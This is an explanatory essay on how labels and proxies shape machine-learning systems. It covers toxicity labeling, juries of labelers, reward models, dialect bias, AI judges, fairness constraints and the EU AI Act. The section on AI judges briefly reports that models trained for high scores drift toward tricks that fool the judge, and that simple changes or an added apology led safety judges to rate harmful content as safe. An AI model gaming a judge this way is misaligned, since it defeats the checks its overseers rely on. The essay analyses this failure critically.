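Suppose 20 people label the friendly greeting containing the n-word. One of the four Black labelers calls it toxic, as do 10of the other 16. These numbers are invented. The platform deletes a comment when more than half the votes, after any weighting, are for "toxic", unless the table gives another cutoff.

| Rule | Share for "toxic" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
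| Majority of all 20 | 55% | Delete |
| Soft label, with deletion only above 60% | 55% | Keep |
| Jury with half its seats for Black labelers | 44% | Keep |
| Black labelers only | 25% | Keep |
| Extra weight for five people who know the dialect, one of whom says "toxic" | 37% | Keep |
| Extra weight for five trained moderators, four of whom say "toxic" | 68% | Delete |

The last two rules use the weights given above, which assume the five experts are right 90% of the time and everyone else 60%. The two rules give opposite results because knowing a dialect and knowing a platform's rules are different kinds of expertise.

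The jury's result depends on how the platform divides the seats. If Black labelers hold a share b of the seats, the average share of votes for "toxic" is 0.25b + 0.625(1 − b), which falls below half once b exceeds one third. The platform can't determine from the labels what share of the seats Black labelers should hold.

### What the experiments found

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to fill 12-seat juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. Non-White members held about three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share of the labelers in the dataset that trained the ordinary classifier, 74% of whom were White. On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions of the chosen jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier.

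On average, switching from the classifier to a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of decisions. Pairs of labelers disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose decision changed and 37.2% of the time on the rest. Some of the reversals may not have been due to who was on the jury, because the experiment also changed the type of model, and the jury model predicted ordinary average labels better than the classifier did.

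Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used ratings on the same scale. Adding labelers' demographics and their answers to a survey about life online to the model's inputs reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69, or 22%. The error in predicting how much the ratings of each comment varied fell by 33%. An error of 0.69 is still large on a five-point scale. The comparison also favours the new model, because the older one had no information about the labelers.

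The results of the Arabic study were less encouraging. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, soft labels and individual labels from a dataset of 6,731 comments. They scored each model against the majority label with macro-F1, which averages performance on sexist and non-sexist comments and equals 1 for a perfect model. For each model and test set, the three kinds of training gave scores within 0.024 of one another, so keeping the disagreement neither helped nor hurt much by this measure.

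Soft labels mainly changed which comments the models did well on. They usually brought predictions closer to the labelers' split on contested comments, where one of the three labelers dissented, and further from it on unanimous ones. A model that simply became less confident about every comment would show the same pattern.

The models trained on majority labels, and the commercial language model GPT-5.6 Terra, misclassified 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. Some of those errors are debatable, since on a contested comment one of the three labelers also disagreed with the majority. But GPT-5.6 Terra also called some comments sexist that no labeler had. In a sample of its errors, it had flagged 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice to women, and all three labelers had called 23 of them not sexist. The Arabic models more often missed sexism expressed as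 advice about women's proper role. GPT-5.6 Terra and the better Arabic model nonetheless had similar scores (0.799 and 0.771), so a platform comparing them with the usual test would not see this difference.

No model in the study could reliably tell clear cases from contested ones, which a platform would need to do if it wanted software to handle the clear cases and people to review the rest. The Arabic models' AUC for this task was between 0.58 and 0.67, compared with about 0.59 for a simple model that only counts words. *Dealing with Disagreements* had reported more promising results. Its per-labeler predictions tracked disagreement better than older measures of uncertainty on all seven of its tasks, but they may still not be good enough to sort comments for review.

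Three labelers are also too few to show which comments are contested. If 10% of people find a comment sexist, a panel of three will split on it 27% of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, the panel will still be unanimous 25% of the time. So even a perfect model of public opinion would often look wrong on this test. All nine labelers were also between 20 and 31, so their splits may not reflect divisions in society as a whole.

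### The people whom models predict badly

Perspectivist models work best for people who tend to agree with other labelers. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how often each labeler disagreed with others about the same texts and compared this with the models' squared error for that person, scaled so that the largest possible error is 1.

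The error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. When labels and predictions are both yes-or-no, that means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 predictions. Having fewer labels from a person made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that the algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions.

That conclusion may be partly right, but a labeler can get a high disagreement score by dissenting consistently or by clicking at random, and random clicks can't be predicted. Yung and colleagues found signs of both. When their labelers chose among 17 relations between sentences, the best per-labeler model was right 25% of the time for people who often departed from the majority, compared with 44% for those who usually agreed with it. The model learned some people's unusual but steady preferences, but it failed with two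 labelers who often chose "no relation" when a passage was hard.

The right method also depends on the purpose. In the same study, that per-labeler model was the best at predicting individuals' labels, with either 5 or 17 categories. But soft labels were clearly better at predicting the overall mix of answers with 17 categories. A platform that only wants to know how divided people are may not need to model individual labelers.

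### Does this only postpone the choice?

Critics can fairly object that a platform that models everyone's view still has to choose whose view to act on. The literature mostly supports them. Xu and Jurgens find that studies report gaps between groups without saying what result would be fair. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers still test models against averaged labels, which brings back the assumption that perspectivism rejects.

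Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform using their method still has to choose the jurors, and that it would get a racist model if it left out a relevant group or picked racist jurors. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can object, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the improper removal of a juror.

Keeping the individual labels is useful even though it only postpones the choice of how to combine them. If the dataset recorded only "toxic", nobody could discover that the greeting's label depends on whether Black labelers get a third of the seats. With the individual labels, a platform can compare several rules and focus on the comments where the results differ. It can also change the rule later without paying for a new dataset. But its users gain nothing if it stores the individual labels and still takes a majority vote.

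Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues suggest choosing a point between "democratic" and "expert-driven" labeling for each task. Medical questions need labelers with medical training, while everyone in a community should have a say in its norms. This approach doesn't determine how much extra weight to give the targets of abuse, but a platform can at least write down the weight it chooses before seeing which comments that choice would delete.

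### Does it stereotype people?

A model that uses race or gender to predict opinions may treat members of a group as interchangeable. Xu and Jurgens warn that this can reinforce boundaries between groups and hide differences within them, and that predictions may rely on stereotypes when a group has few labelers. Sirotkina adds that most perspectivist work reduces disagreement to a single social dimension, although people belong to several groups at once.

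Some designs make this worse by combining each group's answers into one label. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) distinguishes this from keeping the different answers within each group. If the platform took a majority vote within each group in the greeting example, it would lose the answers of the Black labeler who objected and the six others who didn't object.

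Gordon and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting individual jurors, though the platform still picks them by group. Demographics may also be less necessary than they seem. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites evidence that models given labelers' personal details often improve by learning individual habits rather than patterns shared by a group. In Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's experiment, survey questions such as which sites people use and whether they had seen toxic content reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, as much as demographics did. Such questions are less intrusive than asking about sexual orientation.

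Even so, a juror's predicted vote is only a guess. The guesses tend to be least accurate for people who disagree with the majority, who are often the people a platform hopes to hear from when it changes the jury. When a decision depends on their votes, the platform would do better to ask some of them.

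## Human preferences and AI judges as labels for language models

As with toxic comments, no record shows which of two chatbot answers is better, so companies ask people. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. To turn it into an assistant, its builders have it write several answers to the same request, and labelers rank them. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that labelers preferred. The builders then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Another language model, called an AI judge, now often does the ranking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI judges are used to supply preferences for training, label datasets, grade finished systems and block unsafe requests.

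The construct is "better", or something narrower such as "helpful" or "harmless". The target outcome might be that the answer helps the person who asked. The proxy is the answer a labeler picked, often after a quick read. A labeler who isn't an accountant may well prefer confident, wrong tax advice to hesitant, correct advice. The labels depend on the judgment of the labelers and of whoever wrote their instructions, and the usual way to combine them is to fit one score to all the choices. "Helpful" and "harmless" can also conflict, for example when someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous. A labeler who is asked only which answer is better has to weigh the two, and the label doesn't record how they did so.

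### One score for two tastes

Reward models usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose half the labelers prefer brief answers and choose the short answer A over the long answer B 90% of the time. The other half prefer detail and choose B 90% of the time. A reward model trained only on the first group's labels would score A 2.2 points above B, and one trained only on the second group's labels would score A 2.2 points below B. A model trained on both groups' labels would give the two answers the same score, as it would if all the labelers had been indifferent and chosen at random.

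The result also depends on who is in the pool:

| Labelers who like brief answers | Choices of A | Score of A minus score of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 |

Training the language model can then exaggerate the majority's taste. A common method rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the original model, with the penalty weighted by β. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.2 and the pool in the last row, the odds are about 28 to 1. Almost everyone gets the brief answer, even if half the users like detail. More comparisons from the same pool would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise.

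A user can fix this problem by asking for more detail. Bias is harder to fix when groups disagree about what is insulting, because the user may not know that the chatbot learned from people with a different view.

### Which English scores higher

There is some evidence that reward models favour mainstream English over African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared the scores of replies in the two dialects. Mainstream replies scored higher when the request was in mainstream English, and generally also when it was in African American English, so a preference for replies that match the user's dialect can't explain the results. Training a chatbot on such scores would push it towards mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

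Speakers of the dialect may not object to that. Some may instead dislike a chatbot that imitates them, and a company would have to ask them to know.

Newer results are less uniform. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated word fragments found only in African American English than to those found only in standard English. In full passages of reasoning, though, the models penalised dialect by an amount that varied with the task and the model. A test using only isolated fragments would therefore have suggested the opposite bias.

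The labelers may not be the only cause, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model already trained on a large body of text. Yang found that during this initial training, two texts with the same meaning but in different dialects changed a model's parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. In nine language models further trained to follow instructions, a simple classifier could identify a question's dialect from the model's internal state at least 99% of the time. These weren't reward models, but the results suggest that a company could recruit a perfectly representative pool of labelers and still get scores that depend on dialect.

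### Writing down what "better" means

A company can also define "better" in writing, instead of leaving it to labelers. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

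- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Minimising harm means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable effects of an action.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- Human agency is about making people better able to understand things, reach their own decisions and act on them.
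- Care involves considering the situation of everyone affected, respecting social and professional norms, and producing dependable work.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to send a furious email to a manager. The chatbot could send it at once, mention that the user might regret it and ask whether to go ahead, or refuse because the user will probably be sorry tomorrow. OpenAI's Model Spec uses an angry email as an example in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI tells the model to raise such considerations where appropriate, but not to treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made, which counts against refusing. OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", so sending the email at once isn't automatically best either, even if the user would have rated that answer highest. In effect,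 OpenAI is warning that immediate approval is a poor proxy for what people want on reflection. A labeler's quick choice between two answers may be a poor proxy for the same reason.

Critics can see and dispute a written definition, as they can a college's published target. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. Mowshowitz accepts that all five values are good but objects that they often conflict. He also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness in a definition meant to produce labels, because labelers most need guidance on hard cases.

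Mowshowitz also disputes OpenAI's decision to treat some of the old guidance as style. When the company retired most of its detailed style rules, it also played down an instruction to love humanity, which he considers a value. The choice of what to classify as style is part of how a company defines "better".

Because OpenAI writes the Spec, its staff also make some decisions that labelers would otherwise make one comparison at a time. Developers and users direct the model within the limits the Spec sets. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that AI companies have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

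A written definition also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic, which publishes a similar document for its model Claude, says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. If a company uses such a document to produce preference labels, someone still has to decide which of two answers follows it better.

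### The case for AI judges

AI judges are attractive as labelers mainly because they are cheap. Even Chehbouni and colleagues, who criticize them, agree that they usually cost less than human labelers. A company can give an AI judge a long specification with every comparison, while a person paid a few cents for a judgement has no time to consult one. If the company changes a rule, it can relabel the whole dataset overnight. AI judges also tend to agree with one another more than people do, and they can spare people from reading or watching traumatic material.

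Chehbouni and colleagues add that the people who do this work often depend on the income, and that replacing them with AI judges does not improve their conditions. This concern is reasonable, but it is separate from whether the labels are accurate.

Consistency is also a weaker sign of good labels than it seems. If 1,000 labelers make independent mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out, but if one AI judge labels everything and tends to prefer longer answers, that preference affects the whole dataset. High agreement can also hide that people would have disagreed, as with the reclaimed slurs.

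### Are AI judges valid?

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for AI judges may be premature, because researchers adopted them before testing them properly. They use Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to organise the problems.

Researchers have mostly validated AI judges by showing that their scores correlate with people's, which is a test of convergent validity. This check works only if the human scores are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use SummEval, a standard collection of summaries with human ratings. The original labelers compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that had AI judges rate fluency, only one used the original definition. The papers also used other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and had the judges rate summaries one at a time or in pairs. A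 correlation between such scores doesn't show that the people and the AI judge were rating the same quality.

There is also evidence that AI judges' scores depend on things they shouldn't. Judges may confuse fluency with relevance, favour longer answers, or give higher scores to text from models in their own family. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, simple changes led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful answers as safe. In another, adding an apology to an unsafe request could make the judge rate it harmless.

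Flaws like these matter more in training than in an ordinary test. A model trained for high scores will drift towards whatever earns them, including any trick that fools the judge, even if it is rare in normal writing.

Several of the objections to AI judges also apply to human labelers. They too work from vague definitions, and some surely favour long answers. The paper shows that agreement with human ratings is weak evidence for an AI judge, but it does not show that people would do better on every task. It also relies on studies of older models, though some of the same faults appear in more recent ones.

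### When more than one rating is reasonable

Agreement is an even weaker test when an item has several defensible ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish a forced choice, where the labeler must pick one answer, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", from a response set, where the labeler selects every answer that seems reasonable. People and AI judges may find the same answers reasonable but pick different ones when forced to choose.

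In an invented example, 20% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 50% think both are. When people in the last group have to choose, one in five says "toxic", so the forced-choice share is 20% + 10% = 30%. The platform wants to hide any comment for which at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label. For this comment, 20% + 50% = 70% do, so it should be hidden.

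| | Calls it "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30% | 70% | Hide |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | Keep |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 70% | Hide |

The percentages for the judges come from running each one many times. Judge 1 never identifies ambiguity, but it happens to match people's forced choices exactly. Judge 2 identifies the same ambiguity as people do but labels four out of five unclear cases "toxic". The usual validation would select Judge 1, which makes the wrong decision.

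Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial language models that rated toxicity. The usual methods selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allowed for several reasonable ratings. This result comes from only one task and five models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A simple improvement is to add a "maybe" option and tell labelers to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

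### Experts who agree only some of the time

Proposals for AI safety research are harder to rate than comments, because it may take months to learn whether an idea works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Another researcher would match an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on a model's score is about 10 points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing.

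Producing labels that other researchers agreed with took a lot of work. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by another Anthropic model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

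| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't improve this. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, so some of the rise could be luck. The benchmark uses only strongly confident judgements in which the researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The 77% is therefore the agreement on pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, and agreement about proposals in general is much lower.

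A stricter count, which includes only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement.

This disagreement limits what a model's score can prove. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the label and a second researcher are each right with probability q, independently. They agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 77% when q is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match only 87% of the labels, and the other 13% would look like its mistakes. If the labels are right 95% of the time, because of the careful selection, a second researcher is right 80% of the time and a perfect model would score 95%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a model that scored 85% might be nearly perfect or might still make many mistakes.

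The uncertainty matters much less for a score of 60%. Under these two assumptions, Fable 5 picked the better proposal 64% or 61% of the time, which is poor either way.

Some pairs may have no better proposal. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, they traced 21% of the disagreements to researchers giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. More careful reading would help with the misreadings but not with the differences in values. The ten researchers came from two organisations, so another ten might have produced different labels.

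The models' mistakes also weaken the case for AI judges. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Explicit criteria also don't help much if the judge applies different ones. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the quality of the answer drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

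Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' preferences. The models' explanations suggest that they often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could score well that way without being able to judge a new kind of proposal.

A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings. But when researchers disagree about whether a technique will work, the best way to find out is to try it.

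## Whether more data, fairness constraints or rules can repair a bad choice

Few builders can settle a disputed label by waiting to see who was right. They are more likely to collect more data, constrain the model to treat groups alike, or change how they choose the label, and lawmakers can require some of these steps. Another option is not to build the system.

### Buying more labels

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when a team collects more labels without noticing that the labels are biased. They used active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next, usually those the current model is least sure about. Some versions also aim at fairness, such as one that keeps requesting examples from whichever group the model currently serves worse.

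The first experiment used American census records from 1994, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. The researchers imagined a team using income as a proxy for another outcome, such as a person's contribution to the economy. To simulate that outcome, they changed the labels of randomly chosen low-earning women to positive until women and men had the same share of positive labels. They then trained models on the income labels, starting with 10 examples and collecting up to 200, and tested them against both sets of labels.

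A model from one of the methods designed for fairness was more accurate for women than for men when accuracy was measured against income, and the gap narrowed as more labels were added. But the model was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated target, and that gap widened. The other four methods showed a similar pattern.

The records can lead a program to collect more data from the wrong group. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about 90% of the time by the income labels, but only about 67% of the time by the simulated target. A program that requests more examples from the group with lower accuracy on the income labels would therefore request more examples of men. The true gap probably widened because ten examples are too few for a model to learn to treat men and women very differently, while a model trained on 200 has learned the pattern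 in the biased labels.

The second experiment used real judgements of 1,471 tweets, each labeled by about ten people. To create a deliberate worst case, the researchers kept only one label per tweet, from the person whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets. As the model received more of these labels, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of tweet shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against a better set, from people told to consider context. The better labels have problems too, because they come from the collection of 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues found that "offensive" labels were correlated with dialect.

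In both experiments, the biased labels also made comparisons between methods misleading. The method that looked fairest by those labels could be the least fair by the better ones. These results show that more data can make matters worse, but not how often it does.

### Which fault does the most harm?

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately damaged seven datasets to compare three faults. By "proxies" they mean features that reveal a person's group, as a first name often reveals gender, rather than stand-ins for the target outcome.

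The researchers removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some or all of that group's positive labels to negative, and tested the models on unaltered data. They also measured how well a second model could predict a person's group from the other features, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their main measure of unfairness was the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that a model identifies. If a model identifies 80% of creditworthy older applicants and 60% of creditworthy younger ones, the gap is 0.20.

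| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | Gap with undamaged data | Gap with the group absent from training | Gap with 20% of its positive labels changed | Gap with all of them changed | AUC for guessing the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
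| Local violent crime, by race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumours, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons. Changing a fifth of the group's positive labels clearly widened it in four. The most harmful combination was biased labels with features that reveal group membership. When all the group's positive labels were changed, the four largest gaps were in the four comparisons where group membership was easiest to guess.

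A small gap doesn't always mean little harm. In the employment data, the model could not easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels also made it miss more employed people in the advantaged group.

For the same reason, removing the features that most reveal group membership can narrow a gap without correcting the labels. In the illness example, the model predicts 18% for group A and 12% for group B, although 20% of each group is ill. If the groups are the same size and the model can't distinguish them, it predicts 15% for both. Equally sick people then get equal scores, which is an improvement, but the model still underestimates both groups' risk.

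Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding people with biased labels may be worse than leaving them out. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, leaving out the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. This evidence is weak, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation between runs.

The two faults also aren't quite comparable, because leaving a group out withholds information about it, while changing its labels trains the model on false information. A model can still work for a group missing from its training data if the features mean the same thing for everyone, but they don't always. The knee-pain network, for example, explained about half as much of the racial gap when its training data included no Black patients. Ceccon and colleagues say nobody should use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

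### Equal error rates on the wrong label

A fairness constraint requires some measure to be equal across groups, even if this makes the model less accurate. The measure usually depends on the label.

Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom are ill. Doctors diagnose all 50 in group A but only 30 in group B, because the other 20 seldom see a doctor. A team requires its model to have the same error rates in both groups, measured against the recorded diagnoses.

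| People the model flags | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded as ill | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Recorded as healthy | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Actually ill | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Actually healthy | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

The model meets the constraint exactly, but it misses 44% of the sick people in group B, compared with 20% in group A. It flags only four of the 20 undiagnosed people.

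Suppose the team finds a better model, which flags 16 of those 20 and five of the healthy people in group B. It finds 80% of the sick people in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in each. But the records count these 21 people as false alarms among 70 apparently healthy people in group B, or 30%, so the model fails the constraint. To pass, the team would have to make it worse at finding undiagnosed illness. A constraint on missed cases alone would have allowed both this model and the first one.

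Some constraints don't use the label. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model to select the same share of each group. That would help in this example because the groups are equally ill. In the health-cost case, however, the tool already selected a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, so equal shares would have taken places away from Black patients, who were sicker. To choose the right constraint, a team needs to know how the groups differ on the target outcome, and a biased label hides that difference.

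Coston and colleagues' simulation of past help had a similar result, even though its labels recorded every outcome correctly.

### Checking the label before training

A small set of better labels can reveal more than a large number of the old ones. Suppose the hospital in the original illness example picks 500 people at random from each group and examines them thoroughly. It finds about 100 sick people in each group, but its records show only about 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The estimated recording rates are therefore 90% for group A, give or take 6 points, and 60% for group B, give or take 10. The hospital can divide its model's predictions by these rates, which gives 18% / 0.90 = 20% for group A and 12% / 0.60 = 20% for group B.

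The people must come from the whole population, because a sample of clinic visitors would leave out those who never go. The correction also assumes that doctors miss mild and serious cases equally often. Still, some evidence suggests that measuring error rates directly is worth the expense. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, the correction for measurement error and past help was more accurate with known error rates than with estimated ones.

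Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, high-quality labels mainly to test models rather than train them. This makes sense if a few hundred good labels could either be added to a million biased ones for training or be used to find out what is wrong with the million.

They also propose a measure for detecting biased labels without outside data. It compares how well a model separates people with positive and negative labels within each group and across groups. The measure rose when they deliberately changed labels, though barely for the reoffending data. But it would miss a badly chosen target that a model predicts perfectly. In the earlier example, where equally needy patients cost less in group B, a perfect model of cost separates high-cost from low-cost patients without error in both groups, so the measure would not reveal the problem.

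Li and colleagues argue that no method can detect label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the builders meant to measure. They define it as

P(Y* = Y | group A) ≠ P(Y* = Y | group B)

which means that the label matches the target outcome more often in one group than in the other. Their general point is right, but the formula is too narrow. If records wrongly describe 10% of group A as ill and 10% of group B as healthy, the labels match equally often, although the errors push the groups' scores in opposite directions.

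Comparing several possible targets before training can expose a choice that would otherwise go unnoticed. Ceccon and colleagues recommend this step but did not test whether teams that take it build fairer systems. The best evidence for it is still the hospital audit's comparison of cost with chronic conditions. The audit used old records, so it shows who would have been selected but not whether their health would have improved.

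A team can also write down why it chose a target, and which alternatives it rejected, before it sees how well a model predicts each one. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed sometimes swapped targets when one proved hard to predict. A dated record wouldn't stop them, but it would let a reviewer see that they chose the new target because it was easier to predict, not because it was more valid.

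The people affected by a system may notice faults that no accuracy test covers. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have reduced the incentive to look after failing kidneys. The proposal was rejected partly because of this problem, which more accurate predictions would not have fixed.

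Consultation can change decisions, as it did when moderators chose the juries in Gordon and colleagues' experiment. But that doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and someone still has to choose whom to consult. Wang and colleagues add that consultation takes time, which reduces the efficiency that developers promise.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks a duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people for credit. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the rules for the data used to train and test them. Providers need suitable practices for, among other things:

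- the design choices they make
- where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected them
- labeling, cleaning and aggregation
- their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- possible biases, including those likely to affect people's health.

The item about assumptions applies to the choice of a proxy. If the health-cost tool fell under this article, its developer would have to state that the tool uses spending as a measure of need. A regulator could then ask for evidence. But the article doesn't specify how closely a proxy must match its construct, or which of several reasonable targets a company should prefer.

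Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that a draft standard on testing for bias opened for public comment in October 2026. Companies that follow an officially published standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the standard's definition of fairness will matter a great deal. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight still leave companies with considerable power.

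According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Partly because of these delays, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 10 yet.

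The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes it easier to look for bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A company can use such data to compare error rates between groups, but the data don't show whether the label is wrong, so the company could also use them to enforce the misleading constraint in the example above.

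Discrimination law starts from the effects of a decision. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. If software that selects for punctuality disadvantaged people with an immigrant background, the employer could therefore have to justify choosing that target, and accurate predictions of punctuality would not be enough.

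In 2025 the Dutch human-rights institute and then France's equality regulator found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job advertisements. As Napolitano explains, both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness that found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements. Outsiders could measure this gap without knowing what the algorithm was trained to predict. The health-cost tool would have been much harder to challenge, because researchers found its fault only by comparing its scores with medical records.

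Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, such as skin colour. A target that disadvantages people in a way that isn't linked to any of these may therefore be unfair but still lawful.

### Declining to build

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime. Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers of a much wider class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. The term covers a program that predicts each applicant's college grades, but not a fixed minimum test score or a program that imitates past admissions decisions.

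Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
2. The public accepted the systems because of these promises, so a system that breaks them is not legitimate.
3. Seven faults undermine the promises.
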